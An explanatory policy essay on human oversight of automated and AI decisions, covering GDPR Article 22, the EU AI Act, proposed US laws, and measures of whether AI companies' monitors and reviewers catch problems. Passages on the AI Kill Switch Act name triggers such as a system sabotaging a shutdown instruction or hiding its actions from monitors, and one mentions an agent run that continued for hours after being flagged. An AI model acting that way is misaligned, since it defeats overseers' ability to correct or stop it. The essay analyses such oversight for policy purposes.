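Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards.

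The word "solely" could let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA sold lenders scores that estimated how likely people were to repay loans, and it argued that only the lenders made decisions. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left unprotected, because the agency would have decided nothing and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

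In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court considered real authority rather than just formal authority. By the same reasoning, a recommendation to refuse housing benefit could count as a decision even if an officer signs it. But the Court did not specify what degree of reliance counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement between officers and the software doesn't settle the question, and an applicant who wants to prove that an officer merely copied the software's recommendation will need evidence that only the office has.

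The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in 2025. It now allows most significant automated decisions as long as people are told about them and can contest them. The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which is a better test than whether a human took part. Token human involvement is also a problem for a California law of September 2026 that deals with employers who leave firing decisions to AI alone. A manager could approve 200 dismissals in an afternoon, and the employer could claim that a person had decided each one.

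Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

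These duties cover most of what an overseer needs, but they set no minimum time per case. The benefits office could train its four remaining officers, give them a stop button and still expect each to handle 250 claims a week. Telling officers about automation bias may also do little to reduce it.

The duties do not apply to anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as deciding benefits, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

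The United States has no general federal equivalent. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an October proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell that would require human oversight in areas such as employment, health care and credit, and would let people challenge decisions that AI influenced. "Influenced" covers much more than decisions made "solely" by AI, so token human approval would be less likely to exempt a decision, but the rule could also cover nearly every decision in an office where staff use AI.

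Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complains that the replacement, which relies mainly on notifying people, removes important safety and testing requirements.

### Checks that the oversight works

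None of these duties shows whether the overseers catch problems. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring that directly inside AI companies. The table lists four of their measures and a weakness of each.

| Measure | How a company would obtain it | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws missed | Hide faults in the agents' work and count those that get past the AI monitors and the human reviewers | Reviewers who suspect a test look harder than usual |
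| Time to review and patch | Add up the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a fix | The company can shorten it by letting AI close the flags |
| Flawed proposals overridden | Mix flawed proposals into the decisions reserved for people and count how many they reject | These decisions may be too rare for a proper sample |
| Limits crossed | Report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision | The company can report only the cases it notices |

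A company can test its whole chain of review by planting flaws, but the result depends on what counts as a catch. Suppose it plants 100 flaws. Its AI monitors flag 90, an automated filter passes 40 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 30. The company missed 10% if a flag from the monitors counts as a catch, but 70% if a person has to recognise the flaw. Pistillo and colleagues describe their measure as the share of flaws that neither the monitors nor the reviewers identify, which a company could interpret as the 10% figure. A flag that nobody understands doesn't fix anything, so a standard should require companies to report the 70% figure.

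Clinical laboratories, like airport screeners, already face such tests. US law requires the laboratories to process samples whose correct results are known but hidden from them, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions. AI companies could similarly let an outsider choose the planted faults, so that the companies couldn't pick easy ones.

Measuring only how long it takes to detect a problem can also mislead. In the incident where OpenAI's monitors flagged an agent quickly but the run continued for hours, a rule that covered only detection would have made the company's response look excellent.

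Pistillo and colleagues describe how a backlog could cause review to fail in an emergency. If an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 transcripts a week, they would need 100 weeks to review them all. During that time the agents could cause further damage and trigger more flags. If more than 50 new flags arrived each week, the backlog would never clear.

The example is a little unfair to Anthropic. Automated filtering already removes nearly all of a normal week's flags before people see them, so another 5,000 would cause a backlog of this size only if the filter removed none of them. People also could read more than the 50 transcripts a week they read now. At half an hour each, 50 transcripts take 25 hours, less than one person's working week, and 63 full-time readers could clear 5,000 in a week. It is less clear whether a company could find that many competent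 readers in time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest treating a sudden rise in review time as a sign that the government may need to step in. They also want companies to report separately any flags that AI resolved without a person, because pressure to review faster could push companies to hand even more of the reviewing to AI.

Testing executives is harder than testing reviewers. If a company makes ten major decisions a year, it might be able to plant two flawed proposals without wasting too much of its executives' time. An executive who catches only half of flawed proposals would still catch both one time in four, so a perfect score would prove little.

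For decisions about research direction, Pistillo and colleagues would track how much computing power agents can use without approval, and would flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. An average can obscure such cases. Suppose a company has 20 equal lines of research, and AI leads all the work in four of them and none in the rest. AI leads 20% of the work overall, but in those four lines people may only be supervising and approving work that AI has planned.

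Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to turn these measures into a common US standard. Existing and proposed laws mostly don't require companies to disclose this information. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require reports like those Anthropic publishes voluntarily on automation levels.

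### Power to stop or slow AI companies

Measurements matter more if someone outside the company can see and act on them. Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside an AI company, where they can examine unreleased models. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Evaluators can warn people about a problem, but they can't stop it unless someone gives them the authority to, and the company decides what they see. Pistillo and colleagues call METR's assessment of Anthropic the most extensive independent one so far. Even in that assessment, METR's plan to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped partway through.

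On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. One advantage of the accord is that it needed no vote in Congress. But because it is voluntary, a company that ignores its auditor risks embarrassment but no legal penalty under the accord.

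The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would make some of this compulsory. Companies training the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). California passed its own law on such organisations in September. The federal bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, supports the bill but thinks the government would have too few tools to use before a catastrophe was imminent. This gap is serious if an AI system can do most of its damage in a few hours.

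The AI Kill Switch Act would create a more direct power to stop a system. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes it, developers would have to keep the ability to restrict or shut down their own models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Possible triggers include:

- a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down;
- a system that hides its actions from monitors;
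- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

An order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might begin by disabling one capability or reducing the system's computing power. The government could also require developers to move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. This matters because it reduces the harm from shutting a system off. But an earlier version may have the same fault, and a benefits office with only two trained officers would be in serious trouble if the backup failed too.

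The bill might also miss the systems that have caused the most concern. According to Anadolu, it covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The incidents of 2026 began inside AI companies, and an unreleased model has no outside users and earns nothing. If Anadolu's description is right, the government might be unable to order such a model shut down.

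In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. His objection about speed is a good reason not to rely on government orders in the first hour of an incident. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to maintain a kill switch, since they could use it without waiting for an order.

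Companies that ignored an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, the fines would add up to a year's revenue in 25 days for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but would take almost seven years to do so for one with $50 billion. The fines would therefore deter the largest companies least.

Representatives introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, and neither had become law by 1 December. They will expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models, so the law would cover the handoff of AI research to AI systems.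 Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds bipartisan support for several AI measures but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

### Acting at the right time

Wallach and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, wanted an institution that would act earlier than an emergency order, which comes after something has gone wrong. They proposed a "governance coordinating committee" for each major emerging technology, to bring together the agencies, companies, researchers and campaigners already dealing with it. The committee would follow the technology, look for gaps in governance and recommend who should fill them. It would not make rules itself, but it could recommend laws as well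 as quicker measures such as industry standards and professional codes.

A committee for benefits software might include housing officers, suppliers, claimants' groups and members of the appeals tribunal. Each knows something the others don't. Officers know how little time they have per claim, claimants know who is being refused, and the tribunal knows which refusals it keeps overturning. Together they might have connected the staff cuts with the wrongful refusals much sooner than the office did.

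The committee is weak because it can only persuade. Companies would probably send better-funded representatives than claimants would, and somebody would have to choose the members. The committee would also struggle, like everyone else, to recognise the moments that matter, although it could at least keep a calendar of commitments with known dates.

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group in the House of Representatives, does a small part of the job of a coordinating committee. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. A coordinating committee would have to look further ahead and include people from outside politics.

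An office could delegate decisions to an AI system in stages, with a test before each stage, so that the timing of the handover depends on the results. Developers already release some models in stages, which Bernardi and colleagues describe as gradually making a system more widely available. If officers thoroughly checked 300 randomly chosen recommendations and found no serious errors, the office could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1%.

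The benefits office also went through stages, so stages alone aren't enough protection. The office had no rule for going back. It could have decided in advance to return the software to the previous stage if, say, a monthly sample contained more than three serious errors, and to keep enough staff to do so. Even with such a rule, success at one stage is limited evidence about the next. An officer may catch a wrong recommendation before it does any harm, but once the software makes payments itself, nobody catches an error until the money has gone.

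An expiry date goes further by ending a machine's authority after, for example, a year unless someone makes a case for renewing it. Under GitLab's advice, by contrast, a firm regularly has to justify not giving a machine more authority.

But renewal can become a formality. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers in 2001, it set several of them to expire at the end of 2005, then repeatedly extended them, and some lasted until 2020. An expiry date also has little effect if the office can't manage without the software. Renewal could therefore depend on whether the officers can still get through a day's claims on their own. At 20 claims each, ten officers could finish all 200, but an office with only two would finish 40 and fail the test.

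### Do rules come too late or protect the biggest companies?

Critics of these rules object that legislators cannot keep up with AI. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes a classic pattern in which technologies emerge and laws then try to catch up. Recent delays support the objection. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but its main oversight duties won't apply until the end of 2027. In the United States, a House committee approved eleven AI bills in July 2026, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

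One reply is that rules about decisions go out of date more slowly than rules about machines. The EU first gave people a right against solely automated decisions in a 1995 directive, long before large language models. The Court of Justice could apply the GDPR's version of that right to credit scores in 2023 because the right depends on how a decision affects a person, however the software works. A rule that officers must decide every refusal of housing benefit would similarly make sense with any model. This reply is weaker for technical duties, such as how to test an agent for hidden goals.

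*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends rules that regulators periodically review and update as they learn. Learning from experience works poorly for extreme risks, so the paper also advises regulators to specify those risks in advance and plan for scenarios that haven't happened. It also recommends that regulators prepare to cope with harm, as well as prevent it, because companies may find ways around a rule.

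Fathom instead wants the law to set the goal of adequately reducing catastrophic risk, and licensed verifiers to compete to find the best ways of checking whether companies meet it. This would let testing methods change without a new law. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. But if AI companies choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be lenient, as critics accused credit-rating agencies of doing before the 2008 financial crisis. Revoking licences would also be a slow way to remove bad verifiers if the failures that expose them happen only once in ten years.

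The other objection is that regulation protects large companies from competition. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but half from one that earns $10 million. Reason warns that the Kill Switch Act could seriously harm competition, and blames years of approvals and paperwork for the weakness of America's commercial drone industry.

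Both federal bills include thresholds meant to avoid this. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its requirements also vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Kill Switch Act has a revenue threshold and applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, so it would exempt a start-up with $10 million in revenue.

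Many different state laws may also favour large companies, which can better afford lawyers in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite would let stricter state laws stand, which would protect people better if Congress sets a weak standard but would leave companies with more than one set of rules. As a compromise, an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have let federal law override, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI models, unless Congress renewed the override.

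A fixed cost threshold becomes less effective as AI gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If prices kept falling at that rate, a system that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years, and a new developer could build an equally dangerous one without coming under the Kill Switch Act. Congress could lower the threshold every two years to keep up, but the rules would then apply to smaller and smaller companies, for which compliance is most expensive.
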